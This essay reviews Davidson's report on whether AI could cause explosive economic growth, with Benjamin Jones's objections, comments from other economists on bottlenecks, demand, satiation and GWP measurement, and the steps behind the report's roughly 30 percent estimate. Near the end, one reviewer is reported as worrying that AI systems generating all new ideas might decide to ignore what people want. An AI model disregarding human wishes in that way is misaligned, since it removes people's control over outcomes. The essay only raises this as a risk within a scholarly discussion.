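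Jones objected to the ratio itself. He agreed that growth had accelerated enormously, for a reason that doesn't depend on ancient statistics. American income per person is now about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starving. If it had always grown by 2 percent a year, it would have been at the starvation level in about 1790, so earlier growth must have been far slower. But nobody knows exactly how slow it was, and the ratio depends entirely on that:

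| Growth before the acceleration | Ratio of modern growth (3%) to it | Applying the same ratio again gives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 10 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 30 | 90% |
| 0.03% | 100 | 300% |
| 0% | Infinite | Infinite growth |

Growth rose by about three percentage points in every row, including the bottom ones, which nobody would take as evidence that growth of 300 percent is possible. Jones concluded that there is historical precedent for growth rising by three points, but not by nearly 30.

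Davidson conceded that the ratio was sensitive and said he would rely on it less. He defended it with an imaginary conversation between two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, so another tenfold rise can't be dismissed. The other replies that growth has risen by only 0.3 percentage points, and that 3 percent growth would be absurd because the economy would double every 25 years. Growth did later reach about 3 percent, as the first economist had thought possible.

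He also suggested counting only growth rates sustained over several consecutive doublings of the economy. This removes the bottom row of the table, because an economy that doesn't grow never doubles, but it doesn't settle whether the precedent is a tenfold or a hundredfold rise.

The story about 1600 works partly because Davidson chose a date before a great acceleration. If the same two economists had met in the 1950s, when GWP grew by 4.7 percent a year, the skeptic would have been right for the next 70 years. Jones therefore has the stronger argument about the number, since the past gives no good reason to expect a rise of any particular size. This also weakens Davidson's growth multiplier model, which measures every change in growth as a ratio. Davidson is still right about the more modest point that an outcome can look absurd and yet happen.

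### A thousand times richer in 25 years

Jones next asked what 30 percent growth would involve. If income per person doubles every two and a half years, people are about 1,000 times richer after 25 years (compounding at exactly 30 percent gives about 700). Over all of history, American incomes have risen to 100 times the starvation level. Jones concluded that people would have to repeat that progress ten times in 25 years, including the equivalents of airplanes, open-heart surgery and satellite navigation.

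Davidson replied that this understates past progress, because between 10,000 BCE and 1500 better technology mostly supported more people instead of making each person richer. He preferred to say that ten years of 30 percent growth would equal about a century of growth at 3 percent, which he agreed was still extreme. The exact figure is 89 years.

Jones accepted the correction but said the growth's plausibility depends on how long it lasts. At that rate, output would rise tenfold about every nine years and be 250 billion times larger after a century. He found such growth more plausible over a limited period, such as a decade.

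This concession narrows the disagreement considerably, because Davidson asked whether growth would exceed 30 percent before 2100, not whether it would stay there. A decade of 30 percent growth easily meets his definition. Jones's most striking numbers count against growth lasting 25 or 100 years, which Davidson didn't need to defend. Davidson also suggested that growth might last longer if GWP included what AI systems and robots consume, but GWP would then no longer measure how much better off people were.

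Davidson also replied that a very large increase in income doesn't require new inventions. Some people already consumed more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while GWP per person was about $10,000. If AI let everyone live as those people did, GWP per person would rise 100-fold, which is about 18 years of growth at 30 percent a year.

Jones answered that this was a different argument, because growth models with AI are about the technological frontier and Davidson was now describing poorer people catching up with richer ones. Most countries don't use the best existing technology, which economists usually blame on weak property rights, corruption, political instability and war. Jones saw no explanation of how AI would fix any of these problems, or inequality within rich countries, which has been very persistent.

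Davidson thought AI could directly fix one cause, a shortage of skills. He pointed out that skilled people who move to poor countries usually earn nearly as much there as they would in rich ones, which suggests that more skilled labor would raise output a lot. But many of them work for foreign companies or aid organizations, whose salaries may reflect conditions elsewhere. AI advice is also less useful to a business that can't enforce contracts or rely on its electricity supply.

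The arithmetic also supports Jones. Raising the whole world to the US average output per person, roughly $65,000, would increase GWP about 6.5-fold, which is only seven years of growth at 30 percent. The rest of the 100-fold increase would have to come from giving everyone what only the rich have now. Davidson wrote that this wouldn't need much new physical infrastructure, which is hard to believe if eight billion people are to have large houses. The rich also spend a lot on well-located land and other people's time. AI can't add to the supply of such land, though it might add to the supply of labor.

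### New equipment and the people who lose from it

Businesses would almost certainly need new kinds of equipment to double productivity every two and a half years. Jones gave the example of travel, where moving from horses to airplanes required airports, supply chains and trained pilots, and made stables and coach drivers nearly useless. A technology far better than the airplane would make airports and pilots obsolete, and at 30 percent growth this would have to happen within a few years.

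Davidson's answer was that AI could raise output a great deal before anyone rebuilt anything. He assumed AI that matched the best people at thinking and learning, and described three steps:

1. AI systems become experts in fields such as law, medicine, teaching and programming by studying what is online. Because people can copy software, one expert becomes millions.
2. They guide workers in practical jobs in real time. A novice plumber with an expert's advice does better work with the same tools.
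3. They control versatile robots in factories and on building sites.

The first two steps need little beyond computers and phones, so they are a good answer to the claim that growth must wait for new infrastructure. Jones replied that they don't escape bottlenecks. As expert services become abundant, their price falls at once, so they shrink as a share of the economy. He calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by only 50 percent. Davidson, who assumed that tasks can replace one another more easily, got a fourfold increase. An economy growing 30 percent a year would reach Jones's limit in about a year and a half and Davidson's in just over five years. Advice alone could therefore start an explosion but not sustain it for long, so the third step, which involves robots, would have to follow quickly.

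*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that humanoid robots could use most existing equipment because it was designed for human workers, so factories wouldn't have to wait for a complete redesign. AI systems could also draw up plans and manage the people who carry them out. Mass-produced goods tend to get cheaper by a similar proportion each time total production doubles. If each doubling cut the price of robots by 20 percent, ten doublings would cut it by almost 90 percent. Slow equipment is therefore a weaker objection to explosive growth once capable robots exist, but none of this shortens the time needed to build the first large robot factories.

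Jones's political argument is harder to answer with engineering. Airlines and pilots will try to block technology that would make their planes and skills worthless. Doctors and lawyers will do the same, and governments are unlikely to dismiss most of their own unionized staff. Rich democracies already struggle with workers who lose their jobs at ordinary rates of growth.

Davidson agreed that resistance could cause significant delays. He suggested that AI might do most of a professional's work while a qualified person signed off on it, but Jones pointed out that this person would then become the bottleneck. Davidson's main answer was again that one fast-growing region would be enough. If it let AI and robots automate its economy, other regions would either copy it or become a small part of the world economy.

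This is a good argument against permanent resistance, but it is weaker when applied to growth by 2100, because a delay of a few decades matters when only eight decades remain. Governments can also act together, or follow the country that makes the chips.

*Too fast to adjust* (2026) models an economy that can absorb only a limited amount of change at a time. Its main case sets the limit at about 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, so moving half of all workers would take 19 years. In the task-based model of automation, 30 percent growth requires machines to take over about 17 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If jobs disappeared at a similar rate, that would be more than six times the limit. Machines could still raise output while displaced workers had nothing to do, but those workers would have strong reason to demand a halt to automation.

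In AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), Jones describes a case where this happened. In the Captain Swing riots of 1830, English farm laborers destroyed threshing machines that had taken away their main winter work. There were few or no riots where people could find other work. The laborers were also extremely poor and couldn't vote. Jones concludes that unrest depends on people's alternatives and political power, as well as on how fast the machines spread. Explosive growth driven by AI that can do nearly every job would leave workers few alternatives, though it would also create more than enough wealth to compensate them. Growth models can't predict whether governments would share that wealth in time, because that depends on politics.

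### Travel and broken bones

Jones doubted that adding machines would always add much of what people want, even if AI could do every task. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but doubling the number of cars wouldn't get anyone across town sooner, and the extra traffic might slow them down. A second robot surgeon wouldn't make a broken bone heal twice as fast. Travel, health care and restaurant meals are all large parts of the economy, and he thought the real constraint on each was invention.

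This differs from the usual worry that machines can't do some tasks. In Davidson's models, capital that replaces workers can expand output without limit. Jones's examples suggest that for some goods, more capital would produce more of the same service, and people would soon have enough of it. Growth would then depend on research even in a fully automated economy.

Transport shows how much invention can achieve and how progress can stall. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) noted that a covered wagon took five or six months to get from Illinois to California, while a jet takes less than five hours. The jet is about 800 times faster, a gain similar to that from 25 years of 30 percent annual growth. But passenger travel has not become much faster since the first jets.

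Davidson didn't answer the travel example directly. He replied more generally that AI systems could move on to whatever people still valued, for instance by inventing treatments that greatly extended life. He is right that GWP can grow quickly without every service improving, and people who can't travel faster may spend their money on something new. But his reply relies on a steady supply of inventions valuable enough to matter to people already far richer than anyone today, so his argument now depends on research rather than production, as Jones wanted.

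Jones has since become somewhat more optimistic about services. In his 2026 talk he said AI might suit the industries where progress has been slow, because so much of their work is mental. He mentioned medical diagnosis, legal briefs and contracts. Making these services cheaper would raise growth more than making food or computers cheaper, because the services make up a larger share of spending.

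### Limits outside the models

Davidson had anticipated some of Jones's points in his own list of things that growth models leave out:

- regulation of AI
- the time needed to extract and transport materials
- physical experiments
- the time people need to adjust to new technology and new ways of living
- ultimate limits on how advanced technology can become
- limits on how fast any complex system can grow
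- bottlenecks that nobody has thought of

He thought it less than 50 percent likely that any of these limits would prevent 30 percent growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question. He also gave several examples of rapid growth to show that none of them is certain to apply.

China's economy grew by an average of 9.5 percent a year from 1979 to 2018, so explosive growth of 30 percent a year would be only about three times as fast. This is the most relevant example because it involves a large country with roads, factories and governments. China's economy became about 34 times larger over that period, which shows that people can live through enormous change. But China could buy machines and copy methods that other countries had spent a century developing, while an economy growing at 30 percent would have to develop its own.

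Some companies grow by 30 percent a year, and people manage them successfully. But a growing company hires workers and buys equipment from the rest of the economy, and often takes customers from its rivals, while the world economy has no outside source of workers, equipment or customers. Similarly, a person whose income rises by 30 percent a year usually adapts happily and wants more, but that person's neighbors, employer and government aren't all changing at the same time.

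Bacteria can double in number every ten minutes under ideal conditions, and phytoplankton can double in a day. Davidson used these examples to show that physics allows complex systems to grow much faster than 30 percent a year. For an automated economy to grow at that rate, its mines, power stations, chip factories and robots would together have to produce a full copy of themselves about every 2.6 years. But bacteria grow so fast only while food surrounds them, and they copy a finished design using a few common chemicals. Industry needs scarce minerals, and a new mine can take longer than 2.6 years to open.

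The examples rule out a general law that complex systems can't grow this fast, but they are little evidence about particular limits, such as how quickly an economy can expand its copper supply. Davidson also argued that the rewards for removing any bottleneck would be huge, and that AI workers could think much faster than people. Both points apply well to regulation and design work, but much less to processes that take a fixed amount of time, the most important of which is the physical experiment.

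### Waiting for experiments

Jones argued that thinking alone can't produce new technology. Any set of facts fits an unlimited number of theories, so researchers need new facts to choose between theories. If an AI system needed a bigger particle collider to test its ideas, it would have to wait many years for the result.

In 2021 he also saw no sign that machine learning was close to taking over general thinking. That part of the review is out of date. By late 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Jones hadn't dismissed AI, though. In KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*, he recalled the hair standing up on the back of his neck as he watched an AI system teach itself a shooting game in 2017. His case against explosive growth depended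 more on the role of experiments than on AI being weak, so progress in AI doesn't refute it.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) turns the argument into a model. He cites Davidson's report and asks what it would take for AI to make progress in a field ten times faster. The answer depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how good it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole project.

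For the last of these, he relied on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the typical field behaved like a harmonic average. In this kind of average, weak results count most. If half of the tasks have a productivity of 1 and the other half become infinitely productive, the average is only 2. A laboratory can do better than that by moving its money to the tasks that are still slow. With perfect AI, progress then speeds up by a factor of

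1 / (h × (1 − s))²

where h is the fraction of today's human research tasks that people still do, and s is the share of research spending that already goes to machines and other non-labor inputs, about one third. Jones's equations give these results if machines start out doing half of all research tasks:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up with perfect AI | How much better machines must get for a tenfold speed-up |
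|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 times | Impossible |
| 25% | 4 times | Impossible |
| 50% | 9 times | Impossible |
| 60% | 14 times | About 120 times |
| 80% | 56 times | About 11 times |
| 90% | 225 times | About 6 times |

The first row assumes that every machine improves. The share of mach

ines' work that AI can do matters far more than how well AI does it. If AI can do only half of what machines do now, because microscopes, centrifuges and buildings do the rest, even perfect AI speeds up progress by just 44 percent.

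Jones expects AI to speed up some fields much more than others. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so AI could speed them up enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments, so progress there might accelerate only modestly, however intelligent the AI. He gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that solved the famous problem of predicting the shapes of proteins. Predicting a protein's shape is only an early step in developing a drug, and most of the later steps happen in laboratories and clinical trials.

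The model probably understates what AI could do in one respect, because it holds the research budget fixed even though progress in the model rises in proportion to spending. In Davidson's feedback loop, the extra output that machines produce also funds more research. Jones leaves this out because he asks how much progress a single laboratory or company can get from each dollar it spends. More money can't make a single trial finish sooner, but it can fund many trials at once, and AI that chooses experiments better might need fewer of them. The estimate of the bottlenecks also comes from differences between human researchers, not from research done by machines.

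Jones points out that the model is too generous in another respect. Faster progress in some fields has to combine into growth for the whole economy, which the slowest sectors again limit most, a problem he calls a "double bottleneck". AI would have to speed up research in most fields, including the experimental ones, before growth rose tenfold. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts his conclusion with the 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

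Jones's and Davidson's positions are closer than the 2021 exchange suggests. Jones wrote in March 2026 that full automation was "still far off", because it requires machines that excel at all physical and mental work and people who want robots to serve them. But in his own model, a tenfold speed-up in research requires AI to take over only somewhat more than half of what human researchers do, and to do it extremely well. They still disagree, mostly about how much of the research behind food, medicine, energy and transport AI can do on a computer, and how soon robots could do the rest.

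Jones thinks smaller accelerations are much more feasible. If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, people would be about 47 times richer after 150 years, compared with 15 times at the old rate. That would change history, although growth would still be less than a tenth of what Davidson calls explosive.

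## What the other economists who reviewed the report said

Davidson published eight reviews of his report with the reviewers' permission. Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl and Leopold Aschenbrenner read the final version. Anton Korinek, Jakub Growiec, Philip Trammell and Ben Garfinkel read earlier drafts. Davidson revised the report significantly after some of the reviews, so a few of the criticisms no longer apply to the published text.

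### Growth in what?

Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, first asked what was supposed to grow. GWP counts final goods, which are things people consume and equipment used to produce them. A data center counts as equipment, but most of what an AI system uses while running, such as electricity and maintenance, is an intermediate good and adds nothing to GWP by itself. If AI systems drove up the price of energy, people could afford less of it, and real human GDP might fall.

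Korinek therefore thought that AI could advance enormously while measured growth stagnated, and he called this one of his central scenarios. He illustrated it with two trading islands. People live on one, where technology hardly changes, and sell oil. AIs live on the other, where technology doubles every year, and sell services. The services are amazing but make up only a small part of what people buy, and people also pay more for energy each year. Human GDP rises modestly while the AIs' own GDP almost doubles every year, and this can continue indefinitely.

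Growth in human GDP depends on the share of spending that goes to AI services. Suppose the quantity of these services people buy doubles every year and nothing else grows. If the services make up 2 percent of spending, they add about 1.4 percentage points to growth. They would have to make up almost 40 percent for human GDP to grow by 30 percent a year.

The analogy leaves out investment, though. Because data center construction counts toward GDP, an AI boom that needed more and more hardware would show up in GWP. Korinek's scenario is more plausible if AI advances mainly through better software, or if AI systems eventually build things for themselves that human economic accounts don't cover.

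Davidson kept GWP as his measure, which suited his original purpose because Cotra had defined transformative AI by its effect on GWP. But Korinek's point limits what a funder concerned about AI risk can learn from the report's answer. If AI systems became very powerful while human living standards fell, the world would have changed completely without explosive growth, so a low probability of 30 percent growth doesn't imply a low probability of AI transforming the world.

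Trammell later argued, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), that GDP growth can slow down even as the economy's capacity to produce grows much faster than before. This is a different way for GDP to miss rapid progress, and it applies even if people receive all the benefits. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose automation makes all existing goods almost free and also leads to a valuable new medical treatment. People might soon spend most of their income on the treatment. If its supply grew by only 1 percent a year, measured growth would fall toward 1 percent, although people would be far better off than before.

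### Laws that may be coincidences

Korinek's other main objection was to extrapolation. Growth models summarize the combined behavior of billions of people, and economists don't fully understand why the summaries work or how long they will keep working. He compared economic growth to the growth in size of living things, which were single cells for billions of years, then became much larger, eventually reaching the size of dinosaurs. Someone who extrapolated that trend would expect animals tall enough to touch the moon by now.

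Another reviewer, unnamed in the published document, made a similar point about a daughter who tripled in weight in her first year. At that rate she would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18, but she weighed just over 100. The reviewer added that biology explains why children stop growing, and that this kind of theory predicts better than a trend line.

Both examples are fair criticisms of Roodman's curve. They are weaker against Davidson's overall argument, because he also used growth theory and expected explosive growth only if AI could replace workers, which he claimed would change the underlying process that drives growth.

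Korinek also suggested that the growth record might have no single explanation. Several unrelated processes could have produced the long acceleration, and several others could have happened to add up to roughly constant growth since then. He would put some weight on steady growth continuing, some on further acceleration, and a significant amount on neither. His suggestion weakens the case for steady growth as much as the case for explosive growth, because if steady growth is a coincidence, its long record is a poor reason to be confident that it will last until 2100.

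Davidson agreed, and he made it clearer in the report that all growth models might leave out something important. His notes on Korinek's review mention two other changes:

- **Accumulable inputs.** The draft had focused on whether labor grows with output. Korinek thought the more general question was which inputs people can accumulate and whether the returns to them are decreasing, constant or increasing. Davidson adopted this framing, which became central to the published report.
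- **Sources of growth.** Davidson explained more clearly how models that take technology as given differ from models that explain it.

In Korinek's framing, growth can accelerate even with constant returns to accumulable inputs, if some outside factor, such as population, keeps rising. But the acceleration can be very slow. If the growth rate were proportional to population, and population rose by 1 percent a year, growth would take about 230 years to go from 3 to 30 percent.

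### Can growth data show when AI is coming?

Davidson asked Korinek whether growth models could help predict when transformative AI would arrive. The models predict explosive growth only once AI can replace workers, so using them to predict when such AI would arrive seemed circular. Korinek agreed. He thought a structural break had changed how growth worked at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and that AI replacing labor would be another. Data from before a break can't show when the break will happen.

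The one exception would be if technology had been getting steadily better at replacing labor for the past two centuries, because economists could then measure that trend and estimate when it would lead to a takeoff. Korinek saw no clear sign of such a trend in the data. Machines have taken over many tasks in that time, but people moved to other work, and labor as a whole remained essential.

More recent data don't clearly contradict him. Workers' share of US output recently hit a record low, which may reflect such a trend but could have other causes. Korinek advised using growth models to decide what to watch, specifically whether the economy is getting closer to increasing returns to the inputs it can accumulate. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's indicators now serve a similar purpose.

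His doubts therefore concern the timing of explosive growth much more than its possibility. He thought people should take seriously the idea that growth could accelerate over periods that matter to them, though not forever. He also wanted the report to say more about physical limits, such as energy, which could hold back advanced AI in the short term. He was less impressed by Davidson's argument that constant growth needs a knife-edge condition, because every theory that makes predictions, including Newton's, imposes strict conditions on the world.

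### People might work less and buy other things

The most pessimistic reviewer thought that even if AI could replace people in every task, the chance of explosive growth would be about 0 percent for gross world product (GWP) and about 20 percent for productivity. The two estimates differ because of what this reviewer expected people to do with their new wealth.

People might work less, as those in rich countries already do compared with their grandparents. If productivity rose by 30 percent a year and a third of that reached wages, real pay would grow by 10 percent a year. Someone who started work at 21 would then earn almost four times as much by 35, and could retire or work every other year. If the supply of labor and capital fell as fast as productivity rose, GWP wouldn't grow at all.

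This could cancel out only a few years of explosive growth. If productivity rises by 30 percent a year, inputs have to fall by about 23 percent a year to keep output constant. If working hours fell at that rate, a 40-hour week would shrink to 11 hours after five years and to less than three after ten. Davidson also pointed out that people could stop working without reducing output if robots did the work instead. The reviewer accepted that capital alone would probably run the economy eventually, but asked how many robot servants one family could use.

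The other half of the objection was about demand. This is the Baumol effect again, in which spending shifts toward whatever improves slowly. Here the effect comes from what people want to buy, so it could apply even if machines could do every task.

A simple case shows how quickly a product with stagnant productivity could slow overall growth. Suppose people initially split their spending equally between two products, productivity doubles every year in one and never changes in the other, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Total output grows by 37 percent in the first year, 13 percent in the fifth and 2.5 percent in the tenth. However long this continues, output never rises more than fourfold.

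Davidson had several answers:

- **Poorer countries.** Billions of people would want much more of what rich countries already have. The reviewer thought this was a good reply and that it might delay the problem by as much as a century, although 30 percent growth would use up the gap much sooner.
- **Very rich people.** Davidson again pointed to what the rich consume as evidence that demand can rise a long way. The reviewer replied that Jeff Bezos doesn't own 60,000 times as many refrigerators as an economist does. He reinvests most of his income, and he probably spends much of the rest on things that take a lot of labor to make, such as a suit from hand-spun yarn.
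- **Competition.** Rival countries might keep spending on weapons however cheap these became. The reviewer agreed.
- **Health.** People might build huge numbers of AI systems to do medical research. The reviewer agreed again, because people always want better health but don't always want more butlers.

The exchange about the rich didn't settle why people want handmade suits. If they only want the fit and the cloth, a robot could spend a thousand hours on every suit, and the supply would depend on the number of robots. But no machine can increase the supply if people want a suit because a person made it. The reviewer expected many people to seek out handmade goods precisely because they are inefficient to produce. That is possible, but the reviewer called it pure speculation.

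By the end of the exchange, a forecast of 0 percent was hard to defend. The reviewer was sure that demand would eventually stop productivity from rising, but thought the limit might be 100 or even 1,000 times today's level, which would take decades or centuries to reach. If the limit is that high, explosive growth could last roughly two decades before demand stopped it.

### Four billion dollars each

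Another reviewer, also unnamed in the published document, found explosive growth plausible for a few decades but doubted that it could continue. This reviewer imagined a world in which AI does all the work, people own everything it produces, and the only purpose of more output is human consumption. People have limited time to consume and limited space on Earth, so they might eventually have enough.

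The reviewer estimated how soon that could happen, using Bill Gates as a rough guide to the most that anyone could consume. His net worth rose by about $4 billion between 2017 and 2018. Average GWP per person was $23,038, according to the Penn World Table, a standard database of national incomes. The number of years needed to get from one to the other at 30 percent growth is

ln(4,000,000,000 / 23,038) / ln(1.3) = 46

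A larger population would add surprisingly little time:

| World population | Years at 30% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46 | 609 |
| Twice as large (about 15 billion) | 49 | 644 |
| 100 billion | 56 | 740 |

Satiation would not be a concern for centuries at 2 percent annual growth, but at 30 percent it could happen within the lifetimes of people who were children when explosive growth began.

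The $4 billion figure is the weakest part of the calculation, because it measures how much richer Gates became, which may have little to do with how much he consumed. But the result isn't very sensitive to it, since each tenfold reduction in the limit brings the date forward by only about nine years. If people had enough at $1 million a year, 30 percent growth could still last for 14 years. The argument is therefore good evidence that explosive growth won't last a century, but almost no evidence that it won't last a decade. It also doesn't cover whether the planet could supply everyone with $4 billion worth of goods, which might be a much tighter limit.

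Davidson replied that research could keep improving what people consume without using more resources, so 30 percent growth might last longer than the calculation suggests. The reviewer agreed that this was possible, but added that people who already had enough might want more variety instead of more output. GWP per person could then grow more slowly or stagnate while innovation and happiness continued to increase. Korinek also questioned what GWP measures, but worried that people might get too little of what AI produces for growth to register, whereas this reviewer worried that they might get so much that growth stops mattering.

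The calculation also led the reviewer to question whether governments should steer innovation toward AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. Some economists, including this reviewer and Korinek, have studied how governments could do this, and the usual reason is to prevent inequality and unrest. If replacing workers could make everyone extremely rich within 50 years, the reviewer asked, why not let it happen and redistribute income during the transition? Davidson thought steering might still be a good idea on balance. The reviewer's alternative also requires people to remain in charge, and the reviewer wasn't confident that they would, because AI systems that generated all the new ideas might eventually decide to ignore what people want.

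### Where the reviewers agreed

None of these three reviewers disputed Davidson's central result, that growth models can produce explosive growth once machines replace people. Two of them found research by AI the most convincing route to it. The one who expected no explosive growth in GWP called it Davidson's best argument, because the number of AI researchers could grow by perhaps 20 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for human researchers. The reviewer who made the $4 billion calculation thought AI might completely take over the search for ideas while people still made the products, and saw no reason why growth couldn't then exceed 30 percent.

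Both were probably too optimistic about research on its own. With φ at −2.1, research effort that grows by 20 percent a year sustains technological progress of about 6 percent a year. That is ten times what 2 percent growth in researchers would sustain, as the reviewer said, but well short of explosive. Sustaining 30 percent progress a year would require research effort to more than double every year. AI might achieve that for a while, but probably not for decades unless it also automated the production of chips and power stations.

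These reviewers' objections about what would follow rapid technological progress are partly incompatible. People can't run out of things to want if AI systems keep most of the gains, as in Korinek's scenario. They are also unlikely to reach Gates's level of consumption if they respond to the first few years of rapid growth by retiring. Someone who finds each objection somewhat plausible should treat them as alternatives and give each its own probability. Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, mostly doubted that technology could advance fast enough, whereas these reviewers mostly asked what would follow if it did.

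Other reviewers' later publications range just as widely. In July 2023, Vollrath asked in *Economic Growth Blog* whether AI would cause explosive growth, and answered no. Growiec (2024), in *Existential risk from transformative AI*, expects transformative AI within one to four decades and thinks civilization will then either grow much faster or disappear. He considers disappearance a serious danger because making AI safe involves theoretical problems that more computing power can't solve.

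## How the report reached its probability

Davidson estimated a probability of about 30 percent for explosive growth by 2100 and set out each step of the calculation in an appendix. He called the method a pragmatic guide that relied on vague concepts and difficult judgments, and warned that others might not find it useful. Few of the reviewers gave a probability for explosive growth.

### Sorting the objections

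Before estimating anything, Davidson sorted the objections by how convincing he found them. He was unconvinced that 30 percent growth is too far outside the historical range, or that models predicting infinite output are too absurd to use. He was partly convinced by three objections: that no large sector was growing explosively, that a few tasks might resist automation, and that outside limits might hold back any human economy. In his appendix on objections, he adds that nobody has confirmed the growth models and that a century of automation hasn't sped up growth.

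In the main text, which assumes that AI replaces all workers, he was unconvinced by the objection that research keeps getting harder. He called it partly convincing in the appendix, which also considers AI that replaces only researchers. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of the economy AI automates.

Davidson ranked the objections to extrapolating from history separately:

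- **Partly convincing:** the ancient data are unreliable, GWP has stopped accelerating, and growth at the frontier stopped accelerating even earlier.
- **Slightly convincing:** the historical models overestimate current growth, give old data too much weight, and don't fit the period before farming.

These objections moved Davidson away from the explosive growth story and toward the ignorance story, but none led him to rule out explosive growth. An objection to a model removes a reason to expect explosive growth without giving a reason to expect that it won't happen.

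Davidson changed his view only partly, and still gave the most weight to the theory that the demographic transition broke the ideas feedback loop. This theory predicts slowing growth without advanced AI and explosive growth with it, so his probability of explosive growth depends heavily on when such AI might arrive.

### The chance of capable AI by 2080

The calculation starts with the chance that people will develop a virtual worker by 2080, meaning AI that can do any task a top human could do remotely. Davidson thought explosive growth would also require rapid progress in robotics, but he believed virtual workers could quickly produce that progress. He didn't defend this belief in the report, although much of the calculation depends on it.

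He chose 2080 because, in the models he studied, growth can take a few decades to reach 30 percent even after machines can do every job. The economy first has to produce enough machines to add noticeably to the human workforce. He considered the date cautious because he expected explosive growth to follow a virtual worker within years.

He combined three sources:

- **Cotra's framework.** Cotra estimated when developers would be able to afford the computing power needed to train transformative AI. Her best guess implied a 70 percent chance by 2080, with a low estimate of 40 percent and a high one of 90. Davidson used 50 percent. He gave less weight to the routes in her framework that need the least computing power, and he suspected that explosive growth might require more capable AI.
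- **A survey of AI researchers.** In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. The average answers implied a chance of about 30 or 60 percent by 2080, depending on how the question was worded. Davidson used 45 percent.
- **Davidson's own earlier report.** As Epoch AI explains, this report treats each calendar year as one attempt to build human-level AI, with a constant chance of success. Davidson drew on similar technological developments in the past to estimate that chance. His best guess came to 15 percent by 2080, with a range of 4 to 30. Over 60 years, 15 percent corresponds to a chance of about 0.27 percent a year.

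Davidson gave Cotra's framework a weight of 0.7 and the other two sources 0.15 each:

0.7 × 50% + 0.15 × 45% + 0.15 × 15% = 44%

Davidson rounded the total from 44 to 45 percent. The framework in his colleague Ajeya Cotra's draft report accounts for 35 of the 44 percentage points, so his estimate is mostly a discounted version of hers.

The sources also forecast different things. The machines in the survey can do every task, including physical ones, while Davidson's earlier report covers only mental tasks. Cotra defined the AI she was forecasting by its effect on growth, so her probability, taken literally, already includes the chance that AI speeds up growth. Multiplying it by a further chance of explosive growth would count the same doubt twice. Davidson mostly avoids this by treating her forecast as one about what AI can do. But he lowered her figure partly because growth might require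 more capable AI, so some of his doubt about growth may still be counted twice.

### The chance that growth follows

The next step is the chance that AI able to replace workers would tend to produce explosive growth if no unexpected obstacle got in the way. Davidson reached 80 percent as follows:

1. He started at 80 percent, the weight he gave to theories in which research is the ultimate source of growth. The main alternatives emphasize the accumulation of machines or skills. He preferred the research theories partly because technology explains most past growth in studies that divide growth among its sources.
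2. He raised this to 90 percent because several of the alternatives also predict explosive growth once machines replace workers. One is Kenneth Arrow's 1962 model, in which companies become more productive through experience.
3. He cut it back to 80 percent because none of the models might be reliable in an economy where machines can replace everyone.

Davidson wrote that most of the remaining 20 percent represents the possibility that no existing theory fits such an economy. He therefore put the chance of this between 10 and 20 percent, which seems low because all the evidence for the models comes from economies that depended on human labor. If the cut in the last step had been based on a one in three chance that the models fail, the 80 percent would have become 60 percent, and the final probability of explosive growth would have been about 21 percent.

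Davidson then estimated a 25 percent chance that some unanticipated bottleneck, such as scarce materials or slow experiments, would prevent explosive growth. He acknowledged having done "very little research" on this question, although he called such bottlenecks one of the strongest objections to explosive growth in his companion post.

Multiplying 80 percent by 75 percent gives a 60 percent chance of explosive growth if a virtual worker arrives in time. Davidson noted that he would have said about 75 percent if he had estimated this directly, so 60 percent might be too low. Multiplying several cautious estimates can give too low a result, but a forecaster who guesses directly can easily overlook obstacles they would notice when estimating each step separately.

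The calculation has no separate step for the objection that some essential work will always need people, although Davidson found it partly convincing. A virtual worker can by definition do any remote job, which removes much of the problem. That leaves care work and other jobs for which customers want a human. Anyone who considers these jobs the main obstacle would have to lower either the 80 or the 75 percent figure.

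### Four possible outcomes

Davidson divided the rest of the century into four outcomes, measured by growth in GWP per person:

- **Explosive growth:** more than 30 percent a year for over ten years, starting before 2100.
- **Faster growth:** more than 5 percent a year for over 20 years, without explosive growth.
- **Steady growth:** an average of 1.5 to 5 percent a year.
- **Slowing growth:** an average below 1.5 percent a year, which he took to mean less than about 1 percent at the frontier.

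The main text defines explosive growth by total GWP and sets no minimum duration, while the appendix uses GWP per person and requires the growth to last at least ten years. Measuring growth per person makes little difference if population grows slowly, but the ten-year minimum matters more. Five years of 30 percent growth would make people almost four times richer. If growth then returned to normal, this surge would meet the main text's definition but not the appendix's. It would also be too short for the "faster growth" category, so the four outcomes don't cover every possibility.

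To complete the calculation, Davidson had to judge what would happen if AI didn't cause explosive growth. If a bottleneck prevented it, he thought there was an 80 percent chance that growth would pass 5 percent first. He doubted that the bottleneck would take effect below that rate, because large countries such as China had already grown much faster. He called this 80/20 split somewhat arbitrary. If AI had no tendency to cause explosive growth, he thought growth was equally likely to stay steady or slow, because advanced AI might at least help keep it steady.

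If no virtual worker arrived by 2080, he gave explosive growth a 2 percent chance. Possible causes include software copies of human minds, radical biotechnology, or something as hard to foresee as the industrial revolution was in 1600. Otherwise, he gave a 65 percent chance that growth would slow. He was 75 percent confident that population growth explains recent income growth, and he subtracted ten points because weaker AI might still raise the growth rate.

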